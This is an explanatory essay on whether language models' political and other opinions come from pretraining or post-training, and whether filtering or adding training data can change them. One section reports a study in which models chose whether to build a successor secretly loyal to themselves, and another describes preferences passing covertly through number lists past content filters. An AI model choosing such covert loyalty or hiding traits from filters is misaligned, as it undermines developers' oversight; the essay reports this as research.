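Waight, Yang and colleagues investigated whether governments influence language models by controlling the news that ends up in training data. Their paper, *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, May 2026), combines six studies, most of them about China.

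Waight and colleagues first searched CulturaX, a large public collection of web text in many languages, for news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared substantial phrasing with that news, about 41 times the rate for documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24% in some cases, according to their companion site. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* reports that only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains. Blocking those domains would therefore miss most of the matching documents.

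A public collection may differ from what a company uses. The second study therefore gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed 3–10% of the phrases as expected, at least as often as they completed phrases from general Chinese web text. This is good evidence that the models had seen the phrases, probably many times, but it doesn't show that the phrases changed their opinions.

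Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 13B on state-coordinated news. After as few as 6,400 documents, the retrained model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time on Chinese prompts about Chinese politics. If the extra training had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%. Some of the effect carried over into other languages, especially those with similar writing systems. State-scripted news had a larger effect than other Chinese media, and a much larger one than general Chinese web text, so the cause wasn't simply more training in Chinese.

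This is the best causal evidence here that ordinary next-token training can give a model a political opinion. But the 80% is the share of comparisons that the retrained model won, not the size of the change, and a slightly warmer tone in most answers could produce it. The documents were also concentrated at the very end of training, and the same 6,400 documents might have had much less effect if they had been scattered through a full pretraining run.

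Waight and colleagues then looked for the same tendency in commercial models. If a model has learned about China's government from Chinese text that the state helped to write, it should be more favourable to that government when asked in Chinese. Nine annotators compared answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and English, without knowing the prompt language. They rated the Chinese-prompted answer as more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. UC San Diego reports that the language made no difference beyond chance on questions unrelated to China, so the models are not simply more positive about everything in Chinese. A separate audit found the same pattern with questions from real users.

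One of the models was OpenAI's GPT-3.5, according to *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026). An American company had little reason to make its model flatter Beijing only in Chinese, so the flattery was more plausibly an accidental effect of the training text than a deliberate choice.

The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of some language. When a country had little press freedom, models tended to be more favourable to its government in the country's own language than in English. For countries with a free press, the language made little difference, and some governments fared slightly worse in their own language. Waight and colleagues describe this result as correlational. Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much text their citizens put online.

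They ran most of their audits in 2023 and 2024, so one of them, Solomon Messing, repeated the core studies on newer models. He found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and how much more favourable models were in the local language than in English, this time across 38 countries. Every newer model was still more pro-government in Chinese than in English on questions about China's leaders and institutions. The newer models also completed far more of the state-media phrases than the older ones had. But they completed more general web phrases too, so the increase is partly due to larger models memorising more of everything.

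DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, ranked first of nine for favourability to China in both languages. A difference between the languages can't explain an opinion that appears in both. We also can't determine from an audit of finished models at which training stage they acquired their opinions, because they have already been through every stage.

### Base models that look neutral

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared models before and after post-training and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied seven pairs, each with a base model and the chat model the same developer made from it. Three developers were Western (Mistral, Meta and Google) and four were Chinese (Alibaba, Baichuan, 01.AI and Zhipu).

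Each model read short descriptions of conflicts between two countries. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace, and B shoots it down. A says the incursion was a navigation error, and B says it was deliberate. The model had to choose which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate prompt, which acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent swapped the countries' order and roles to cancel any general preference for the first country or for the defender. Their main analysis used 31 of their 79 scenarios, mostly those in which a model usually chose different countries for the two questions.

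Favourability to China was measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of choosing China divided by the probability of choosing the other country. Zero means no preference, and +1 means the model is about 2.7 times as likely to choose China as the other country.

Six of the seven base models leaned against China in English, with log-odds between −0.73 and −0.15. Post-training moved all three Western models further against China, by 0.72 to 2.04, and moved three of the four Chinese models in China's favour. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed the most, from −0.15 (nearly even odds) to +2.91 (about 18 to 1 for China). According to Bladon and Bent, Qwen's pretraining text was mainly Chinese. Its base model still did not openly favour China, which suggests that Chinese pretraining text alone is not enough to make a model do so on this test.

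Some of these scores are only loosely "near neutral". A log-odds of −0.73 means odds of about two to one against China. Mistral's base model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 0.04%, so its preference between them may mean very little.

The seventh base model, Zhipu's GLM 4, is an exception. It started at −1.47, a clear preference against China, and post-training brought it to −0.10. Bladon and Bent suspect, but couldn't verify, that Zhipu had already mixed instruction-style examples into the base model's training, which would make it a poor test of pretraining. If Zhipu hadn't, pretraining gave one of the seven models a strong preference, and post-training nearly removed it.

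All the models had 7 to 9 billion weights, far fewer than the largest commercial systems, and may not be representative of them. The link to the developer's country is also weak for most of the sample. Six of the seven models moved in the expected direction, but with so few models this could easily be chance (p = 0.125). A test that also accounted for the size of the changes gave p = 0.032. Qwen was the only chat model that clearly favoured China.

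Even Qwen's preference depended on the format. When Bladon and Bent let it write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, its score fell from +2.91 to +0.84, and it chose China about as often as the other country. Röttger and colleagues found the same sensitivity to forced choices with the Political Compass Test.

The most serious difficulty is that a multiple-choice test may not bring out a base model's opinions. A base model hasn't been trained to answer such questions in a way that reflects the associations it would use in a news story or a forum post. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they can't tell whether post-training creates a bias or makes an existing one visible to their test. They think the Qwen results favour the first explanation, because the test detects a preference in the chat version and so can detect one in that model family. But this shows only that the test works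 on the chat version.

They also can't show which part of post-training caused the shifts, or whether the developers intended them. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* notes that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, which gives Chinese developers a reason to intervene deliberately. But *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's location can also affect which texts and languages it uses for training. It is hard for outsiders to separate this influence from deliberate intervention.

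### Changing one stage at a time

Researchers can better separate the effects of the training stages if they train the models themselves. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and saved copies during training. They asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supporting, neutral or opposed.

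The choice of fine-tuning data made a large difference to the opinions the model expressed. Fine-tuning Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, with most of the change in the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning the same base model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, barely changed that probability but raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15. WildChat probably made answers more neutral because GPT-3.5 tended to give cautious, noncommittal answers, which the new model learned to imitate.

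Preference training usually changed the model's stances less. Bhatia and colleagues tried three methods on UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset. Most of the changes were small, although one method raised support for climate action by 0.27, more than training on Alpaca had raised support for immigration. They attribute the generally small effects to the preferred and rejected answers in common preference datasets, which tend to express almost the same values, so training on them does little to change the model's stance. When they built a dataset in which the two answers did differ in values, preference training could change the model's stance.

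Bhatia and colleagues conclude from this that SFT generally establishes a model's values. A safer conclusion is that SFT can strongly change the stances a model expresses. They leave the influence of pretraining for later work, and experiments that start from the same base model and change only the later training can't measure it.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, varied both pretraining and fine-tuning. They fine-tuned each of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on the instruction data its own developers had used and on the data used for the other model. They repeated each combination with three random seeds. Similar biases in models with the same base would point to pretraining as the source, while similar biases in models with the same instruction data would point to fine-tuning.

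Itzhak and colleagues measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. In anchoring, for example, a model recommends a larger allocation if the prompt first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. Models with the same base model had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same fine-tuning data. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned on the same two datasets gave the same result.

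The anchoring result may not transfer to opinions, such as those about immigration or Tarnwick. A few thousand fine-tuning examples can easily demonstrate a polite, neutral answer about immigration, but they may rarely involve anchoring. The main experiment also used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small number of added weights, and this could understate the effect of full fine-tuning. But the Llama and Mistral models were fully fine-tuned, so LoRA probably doesn't fully explain the result.

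### Can pretraining and post-training both be responsible?

The findings are easier to reconcile if pretraining supplies associations and post-training affects which of them a model expresses. A base model would have learned both columns of the invented table. Training it to write like a careful news reporter would make "careless" rare in its answers without changing what it would predict in a forum post.

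The mathematics of preference training gives a more exact version of this idea. Bhatia and colleagues set out the formula behind DPO, which relates a model's probabilities to a reward r for each answer. Rearranging it for two possible answers A and B gives

log [π(A) / π(B)] = log [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] + [r(A) − r(B)] / β

Here π₀ gives the probabilities before preference training, and π gives those after ideal training. The number β controls how strongly training penalises departures from the earlier model. The new log-odds are the old log-odds plus a term that depends on the rewards.

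Suppose a model is choosing between "Tarnwick is careless" and "Tarnwick is careful", with a 60% chance of "careless". A push of −2 lowers the log-odds from about 0.41 to −1.59, and the chance of "careless" drops to 17%. If an angry customer's message raises the starting chance to 95%, the same push lowers the log-odds from about 2.94 to 0.94, and the model still calls Tarnwick careless 72% of the time. A developer who tested only the first prompt would think the opinion had mostly gone.

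The formula applies only to ideal preference training, but it shows why different tests can point to different origins for a model's opinions. When the base model has a strong association, post-training may change the answer only slightly. When the base model has almost no preference, as may be the case between two countries in an airspace dispute, even a modest change from post-training can decide the answer. That change may itself reflect opinions from web text, since developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model.

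A base model's neutral score on a bias test doesn't prove that pretraining was irrelevant to a bias that appears after fine-tuning. Itzhak and colleagues tested whether a conclusion's believability affects models' judgements of valid arguments. Both of their base models scored close to zero, but after fine-tuning, T5 scored +0.50 and OLMo −0.32. Comparing only these scores would suggest that fine-tuning was responsible, just as Bladon and Bent attribute geopolitical bias to post-training. Yet when Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning data, the base model predicted the overall pattern of biases better than the data did.

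Bladon and Bent's results for different languages also support a role for pretraining. All seven of their base models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, by 0.06 to 0.81 log-odds. Waight and colleagues' explanation predicts this shift, which was present before post-training. Across the seven families, post-training didn't reliably make it larger. However, the shifts are small, and the two largest came from Mistral and GLM, whose base models are the hardest to interpret. The Chinese scenarios also imitated the style of Xinhua, the state news agency, which may have helped to produce the shifts.

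Bladon and Bent found further evidence of this when they replaced the real countries with fictional ones. The chat version of Qwen favoured Zhaodong, whose name sounds Chinese, and was hardest on Bretherland, which sounds English. Mistral's chat model did the reverse. Alibaba can't have trained Qwen to favour a country invented for the experiment. More likely, the model had learned in pretraining which names sound Chinese, and post-training changed how that association affected its answers.

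Post-training can also add opinions, not only select among those learned in pretraining. SFT uses the same next-token training as pretraining, and if 6,400 news documents can shift Llama 2's view of the Chinese government, a similar number of fine-tuning examples presumably could too. Fine-tuning on Alpaca made Llama 3 more supportive of immigration as well as more cautious.

A better test would repeat Itzhak and colleagues' swap experiment with opinions instead of cognitive biases. Researchers would take two base models whose pretraining texts express different opinions about a set of companies, give each model the same two kinds of post-training, and measure the results with tasks that work on both base and chat models. Swapping company names in ordinary documents would suit this better than survey questions, since a base model can continue a document even if it can't answer a survey.

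The source of a model's opinion may well differ between entities. Developers have commercial and legal reasons to care how their models discuss China or immigration, and their post-training data contain examples on such subjects. Few fine-tuning examples are likely to mention a maker of electric heaters such as Tarnwick, so a model's low opinion of the company probably comes mostly from pretraining, including what the model learned about other companies that recalled their products. Post-training may still affect how bluntly the model expresses that opinion.

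## Can opinions be filtered out of the training data?

If a model's low opinion of Tarnwick comes mostly from web text, developers could try to remove it by deleting the text that expresses it and training again. They already filter spam, duplicates and abuse out of training data. Opinions are harder to filter, partly because no classifier finds them all, and partly because a model can infer an opinion from facts that the filter leaves in.

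### How a filter works

A filter uses a classifier to score every document for some unwanted property, such as hostility towards a company. The developer sets a threshold and drops every document that scores above it. A lower threshold removes more hostile documents but also more harmless ones.

A gentler option is to keep the flagged documents and give them less weight. Training then reduces

Σ w(d) · L(d)

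summed over all documents d, where L(d) is the sum of −log p over the document's tokens and w(d) is its weight. A weight of 0 deletes the document, 0.5 halves its influence, and 2 does about the same as including it twice.

The filtering itself can take little computation. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter for text about biological threats. It first checks each document against a list of terms such as "pathogen" and keeps the roughly 92% that contain too few of them to need further checks. A small language model, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, then scores the rest. This second stage took less than 1% of the computation used to train the main model.

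Retraining the main model is the expensive part. A developer can't remove documents from finished weights, so trying a new filter means repeating some or all of the pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips for each of its models, which had only 6.9 billion weights. That is more than two years on a single chip. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) reports about 1.5 million GPU-hours for a model with 30 billion weights, trained by the Latvian company Tilde. To measure what a filter did, a developer also needs a second model trained on the unfiltered text. Developers won't repeat this process each time a manufacturer complains.

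Filtering out whole documents also removes facts. Suppose a news report gives the model number of the faulty Tarnwick heater, explains how to claim a refund, and quotes a customer who calls the company careless. If the filter drops the report, the training data loses the heater's model number and the refund instructions too. Deleting only the sentences that contain opinions would keep more facts, but many sentences state both a fact and a judgement.

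### What the classifier misses

A filter can leave a collection more one-sided than it was before. Ceron and colleagues tested their political classifier on 145 documents from a pretraining collection. It caught 81% of the left-leaning ones and 89% of the right-leaning ones. (Statisticians call this share the classifier's recall, which has nothing to do with recalling heaters.)

Suppose a collection contains 100,000 left-leaning and 50,000 right-leaning documents, and the classifier detects them at these rates and labels the rest neutral.

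| | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 100,000 | 50,000 | 2.0 |
| After deleting every document caught | 19,000 | 5,500 | 3.5 |
| After thinning out only the left-leaning documents caught | 63,500 | 50,000 | 1.3 |

Deleting every document the classifier catches multiplies the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents by the ratio of their miss rates, 0.19 / 0.11, which raises it from 2.0 to about 3.5. The filter removes 84% of the political documents, but the left-leaning share rises from 67% to 78%. A model trained on the remaining text might end up with weaker opinions that post-training could easily change, or with much the same opinions as before.

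The exact figures are unreliable because the test included only 81 left-leaning and 64 right-leaning documents, so the gap between 81% and 89% could be chance. The classifier may also have labelled some of the missed left-leaning documents as right-leaning, and a filter that removes both sides would still delete those. The evidence is stronger for news articles, where the test was much larger. The classifier again missed a larger share of the left-leaning articles, and it labelled most of the ones it missed as neutral. It also labelled 14% of the neutral articles as political, so a filter built on it would delete a good deal of ordinary reporting.

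The last row of the table shows rebalancing. The classifier has caught 81,000 left-leaning and 44,500 right-leaning documents. The developer keeps all the right-leaning ones and a random 44,500 of the left-leaning ones. The documents the classifier missed still tilt the total to the left, but they now make up a small part of it, so the ratio falls to 1.3. An imperfect classifier therefore does less harm when a developer uses it to rebalance a collection than to purge one.

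Rebalancing the data by removing documents from one political side would also reduce what the model learns about the subjects that side covers more. In the collections that Ceron and colleagues studied, left-leaning documents dealt more with renewable energy, affordable housing and minority rights, and right-leaning ones more with taxation, gun laws and Christianity. Ceron and colleagues don't recommend an equal balance, because giving every view equal space could mean including defenses of Nazism. They leave to future work the question of how much changing the data would change a model's stances.

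### Deleting only the insults

A developer who cares about one company might delete only the hostile text about it. In the invented counts used earlier, "careless" followed "Tarnwick is" in 60 of 100 forum posts, and "reliable" followed it in 20. If a perfect filter deletes every "careless" sentence, 40 forum posts remain, of which 20 say "reliable" and none criticize Tarnwick. A model trained on them would give "reliable" a probability of 50% in a forum post, up from 20%, so the filter would replace a negative slant with a positive one.

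The developer could delete the praise as well. That would leave 115 of the original 200 sentences from forums and news reports, and 85 of them mention the recall, so the recall's share of the text would rise from 43% to 74%. A model could still infer from the recall, by analogy with other companies' recalls, that Tarnwick is careless. To block that inference, the developer would also have to delete mentions of the recall, or delete the angry comments about every company's recalls. Deleting those comments would remove much of what a model can learn from web text about which companies handled recalls badly.

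### Dangerous biology

The best evidence that filtering can work comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who tried to keep models from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on the full data and some on filtered data. Their strict filter dropped every document flagged by a word list, without a second filtering stage, and removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

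The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about this material when the test scored each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, where a model can sometimes guess from the options. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 training steps, while safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid one of those later safeguards but not the filtering. Filtering is close to erasure because the weights contained little for retraining to bring back.

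The filtered models could still answer a question when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. Similarly, a chatbot that searches the web, as BlenderBot 3 did, could find hostile reviews that a filter had removed from its training text.

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering works this well on everything. They also examined models that other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxicity, and found that these were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered text. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity, which require no such knowledge.

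This conjecture is based on a few models that differ in many ways, but there is a simple reason to think it is right. A model trained on no text about a laboratory technique is very unlikely to reconstruct it by chance. To produce an opinion of Tarnwick, though, a model only has to choose between "careless" and "reliable", and both words appear many times in similar sentences in its training data, even if every opinion of Tarnwick has been removed.

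If so, a filter would work better on the facts in Tarnwick's record than on the opinions it is meant to remove. The date of the recall, the number of heaters and the thermostat fault are precise and appear in few documents, so a filter could remove them fairly thoroughly. The word "careless" would be much harder to keep out.

### Russian propaganda

Tilde tried to filter out Russian state propaganda, which is closer to opinion. Its TildeOpen model covers 34 European languages, including Russian. Bergmanis and colleagues first blocked web domains that regulators and others had linked to propaganda, but the remaining Russian text still contained strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material. This fits Waight and colleagues' finding that most of the Chinese text that matched state-coordinated news came from outside known government and news domains.

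Bergmanis and colleagues then sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that groups documents by the words that tend to occur together. They deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

These clusters group texts by topic much more than by viewpoint. An exiled Russian journalist's report on the war in Ukraine shares much of its vocabulary with a state broadcaster's, so the filter probably deleted both. That loss may be acceptable for a model meant mainly to serve smaller European languages, but this kind of filtering would be a poor way to make a model even-handed about the war. The clustering step also covered only Russian, although the same claims circulate in other languages. The 5% figure measures how much text Tilde removed, not how much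 the model's opinions changed.

### Side effects of toxicity filters

Deleting all text about LGBT people to remove hostility towards them would repeat a mistake made in earlier attempts to filter toxic language. Three studies from 2021, led by Dodge, Welbl and Xu, found that such attempts came partly at the expense of harmless text by and about minorities. O'Brien and colleagues cite them as evidence of cultural bias in filtering. A list of offensive words catches abusive posts, but also posts in which people describe abuse they have received or use a reclaimed word about themselves.

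*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports another drawback of filtering. Removing toxic text made a model less likely to write such text, but also worse at recognising it. A filter that kept only high-quality text made the model's own writing more toxic. Filtering for one property can change another in a way the developer didn't expect.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and asked whether toxic training text might be useful. Their argument starts from the idea that a model represents many properties as directions in its activations. A model has more properties to represent than it has dimensions, so some of these directions must overlap. If vᵢ is the direction for property i, scaled to length 1, its overlap is

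E(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other properties j

A developer can push the activations along vᵢ without changing any other property when E(i) is 0, but when it is 1, vᵢ coincides with another property's direction and the developer can't change one property without the other. In a toy model by Li and colleagues that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions, a pattern that was rare in the training data overlapped more with the others, and its overlap fell as the researchers added examples of it.

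They tested the idea on a real language model with about a billion weights. They pretrained versions of it on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They applied several methods of reducing toxicity to each version, including activation steering, which shifts the activations away from the toxic direction while the model writes. The table shows toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 for one set of prompts.

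| Remedy | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan text made the base model more toxic, but after every remedy the 4chan model was less toxic than the clean model given the same remedy. The difference was large for steering and DPO and slight for SFT. Strong steering also damaged the 4chan model's general ability to predict text, so its toxicity score of 2.6 overstates the benefit. It is fairer to compare medium steering on the 4chan model with strong steering on the clean one, since they did about the same damage. The 4chan model was still far less toxic (8.2 against 19.8).

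The explanation is less well supported than the result. Probes for toxicity were only about one percentage point more accurate on average in a model trained with 4chan text, although accuracy improved more for some attention heads. The benefit also stopped growing at around 10% 4chan text, and all the models were very small.

If the finding extends to opinions, deleting all hostile reviews from the training data may make the model's hostility harder to control later, because the model will represent hostility less distinctly. Deleting only the reviews of Tarnwick would carry little of this risk, since the model would still learn hostility from other reviews.

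### Adding text instead of removing it

Tice and colleagues tested the effects of removing text about AI from the training data and of adding more. Web text contains many stories and articles in which AI systems deceive people or seize power, and the researchers suspected that a model told "You are an AI assistant" might behave the same way. They pretrained one model on ordinary text and another on text they had filtered with a word list to remove most discussion of AI. They pretrained two more on ordinary text plus about 1% machine-written documents about AI systems, which behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

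Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, such as building a successor that serves its developers' goals or building one secretly loyal to the model. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The last column gives a range because Tice and colleagues tested the post-trained models with four versions of the instructions placed before the question.

| Pretraining text | Base model | After post-training |
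|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 34–41% |
| Filtered | 31% | 28–33% |
| Ordinary plus unfavourable documents | 51% | 21–27% |
| Ordinary plus favourable documents | 9% | 9–14% |

Filtering improved the base model by 14 percentage points, but after identical post-training the improvement was only 4 to 10 points, depending on the instructions. Adding favourable documents improved the base model by 36 points, and the improvement was still 22 to 29 points after post-training. Combining the two worked better than adding favourable documents alone in the base model, but made little difference after post-training.

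The third row resembles the 4chan result, since the model trained on extra stories about bad AI behaved better after post-training than the ordinary one. But this depended on timing. When Tice and colleagues added the unfavourable documents only near the end of pretraining, the models still chose the bad action 42–48% of the time after post-training, so it isn't safe to add hostile text and assume that later training will make it useful.

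On a separate personality test, the filtered base model scored higher than the ordinary one on traits such as narcissism. Tice and colleagues think it had learned little about how AI systems behave, so its answers were closer to chance. Filtering out text about a subject may make a model's answers on that subject unpredictable, which a tester could easily mistake for neutrality.

The added documents may have worked so well because many of them described an AI that considered the bad action and rejected it, and a filtered model would rarely have seen such reasoning. The researchers also wrote them to fit the test, with about 2,800 favourable documents for each question in one part of it. But the rate of bad choices fell just as sharply in the other part, from 40% to 6%, even though that part had no matching documents. This counts against simple memorisation and shows that a model can apply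 a judgement to situations its training text never described, which is how "careless" might return after a filter had removed it.

O'Brien and colleagues had much less success with adding text. They mixed false statements about dangerous biology into the last part of pretraining, hoping to outweigh the true ones, and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. The two studies suggest that removing text works better for limiting what a model knows, while adding text works better for changing its tendencies, but two studies with models of the same size are weak evidence for a general rule.

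Adding text also takes far less compute than filtering. In one version, Tice and colleagues trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the original training, with half of them from favourable documents. After post-training, the model chose the bad action only 9–15% of the time. The models trained on favourable documents lost 2 to 4 percentage points on average across seven tests of general ability.

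It isn't obvious what a developer should add for Tarnwick. Thousands of articles praising its heaters would amount to advertising and replace one unsupported opinion with another. It might be better to add reviews of many companies in which the writer mentions an old recall, then rates the new product on its own test results. These would show how to use the fact properly without favouring any company. But Tice and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to test how a model chooses when it plays an AI, with one training run per condition. It is unknown whether the method would change a model's rating of a fan.

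### Preferences hidden in numbers

Filtering documents for opinions works only if the opinions are visible in the text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a case where they are not, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe and repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). A "teacher" model receives a system prompt saying that it loves cats, and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators. They fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the prompt about cats, and ask for its favourite animal. The student says "cat" more often than it did before fine-tuning.

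This could matter to developers who fine-tune on text written by other models, because a search for hostile words would not find a dislike of Tarnwick in a list of numbers.

The effect turns out to be fragile. Nief and colleagues found it in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1, and only when they fine-tuned with LoRA. This method leaves a weight matrix W₀ unchanged and learns a small correction to it:

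W = W₀ + (α / r) · BA

Here B and A are two thin matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r sets how many numbers training can adjust. A 4,000 by 4,000 matrix has 16 million weights, but a rank 8 correction to it has only 64,000. The preference for cats passed on most strongly at rank 8, and the preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect weakened at much lower or higher ranks and disappeared when Nief and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights.

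The effect also depended on the system prompt. Qwen named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning. After it was trained under its usual system prompt on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves, it named them in 50.4% of answers under that prompt, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. Nief and colleagues switched the LoRA correction on and off at individual tokens and traced most of the effect for cats and eagles to the word "Qwen" in the prompt. The student had apparently learned to imitate both the teacher's numbers and its preference whenever that word appeared.

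Pretraining adjusts all the weights, so these results give little reason to fear that preferences spread this way through pretraining text. Fine-tuning is more of a concern. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues' explanation may not cover those cases. The experiments concern favourite animals, trees and bands, and an opinion of a company may not spread as easily. Still, a developer who uses LoRA to fine-tune a model on another model's output should test the other model's opinion of Tarnwick, and should test the new model both with the system prompt used in training and with others.

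## How much of an opinion does fine-tuning remove?

Repeating pretraining is expensive, so developers are more likely to fine-tune the finished model, which can take as few as a thousand examples. Fine-tuning clearly changes what a model says about the subjects in those examples, but it is less clear whether the change lasts or extends to the other places where an opinion can show.

### Re-weighting the base model

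Preference training has two aims that pull against each other. It tries to raise the average reward of the model's answers while keeping the model close to what it was before, since a model that chases reward alone may drift into strange text that happens to score well. For a prompt x, training maximises

Σ π(y|x) · r(x, y) − (1/β) · Σ π(y|x) · log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

with both sums running over all possible answers y. As before, π₀ gives the probabilities before preference training, π gives those after it, and r is the reward. The second sum is zero when π and π₀ are the same and grows as they move apart. A larger β makes moving apart cheaper. (This β is the reciprocal of the one in the DPO formula above, which divided the reward instead of multiplying it.)

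When π is the best it can be, moving a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. That requires r(x, y) − (1/β) · log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] to have the same value for every answer. Solving for π gives

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, describe this as the result that real preference training approximates. Training multiplies each old probability by a factor that depends on the reward, then rescales.

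Suppose a base model answers a question about Tarnwick critically 80% of the time and neutrally 20% of the time. If both answers earn the same reward, preference training multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, and the split is still 80 to 20 when training finishes. For an even split, the neutral answer's multiplier must be four times the critical answer's, so β times the difference in reward must be ln 4, or about 1.39.

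| β × (neutral reward − critical reward) | Critical answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 1.39 | 50% |
| 4.33 | 5% |
| 5.98 | 1% |

Preference training multiplies each answer's old probability by a number that depends on the reward. That number is never zero for a finite reward, so training outweighs the opinion without reducing the probability of critical answers to zero.

### Prompts that training never covered

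The formula applies to one prompt at a time. If a prompt wasn't in the fine-tuning data, training never computed a reward for it, and the fine-tuned model's answer depends on how the weight changes made for other prompts carry over to it.

The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training it to answer "Is Tarnwick a careless company?" neutrally will probably also change its answer to "What do you think of Tarnwick?" It might not change the model's response when asked to rate the safety report for a fan made by Tarnwick from 1 to 5, because that request has much less in common with either question. The training could also affect too much, making the model stop criticising manufacturers altogether, including those that deserve it.

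The objective doesn't guard against either mistake. Even the penalty for departing from the old model covers only the prompts used in training.

### Reward models have leanings too

Even on the prompts that training covers, the reward may not be neutral. Christian and colleagues tested whether a reward model keeps some of the values of the language model it was built from. They studied ten leading open-weight reward models, some based on Google's Gemma 2 and others on Meta's Llama 3 family.

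The idea came from an earlier experiment, in which some of the same researchers had reward models score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, and a Llama-based one scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

For the larger study, Christian and colleagues wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They had the reward models score words from a list that psychologists use to study two broad values: agency, which is about individual achievement ("success", "skills"), and communion, which is about relationships ("love", "friends"). When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower.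 The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). The pretrained Gemma and Llama models already showed the same pattern in their word probabilities, so the reward models most likely inherited it.

The researchers then trained their own reward models from small Gemma and Llama chat models, using the same comparisons for both. In a run on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed at first but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. More comparisons helped, and it took roughly 100,000 to mitigate the difference. Even with that many, reward models built on Qwen 2.5 still differed from the other two. Another team's Gemma and Llama reward models differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that team's method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may also preserve its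 values.

The experiments tested one-word answers and very broad values, so the 100,000 figure doesn't apply to opinions of companies. The problem could well be worse for Tarnwick, because general comparisons probably cover friendship and success but never a small heater maker. The reward model's view of Tarnwick would then come almost entirely from the language model it was built on.

A slanted reward can even strengthen an opinion. If the reward model scores the critical answer 0.5 higher after scaling, the odds of a critical answer in the example above rise from 4:1 to about 6.6:1, or from 80% to 87% of answers.

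### Does the old behaviour come back?

Even if the developer's fine-tuning makes the model treat Tarnwick fairly, customers often fine-tune the model again for their own purposes, which may undo some of that change.

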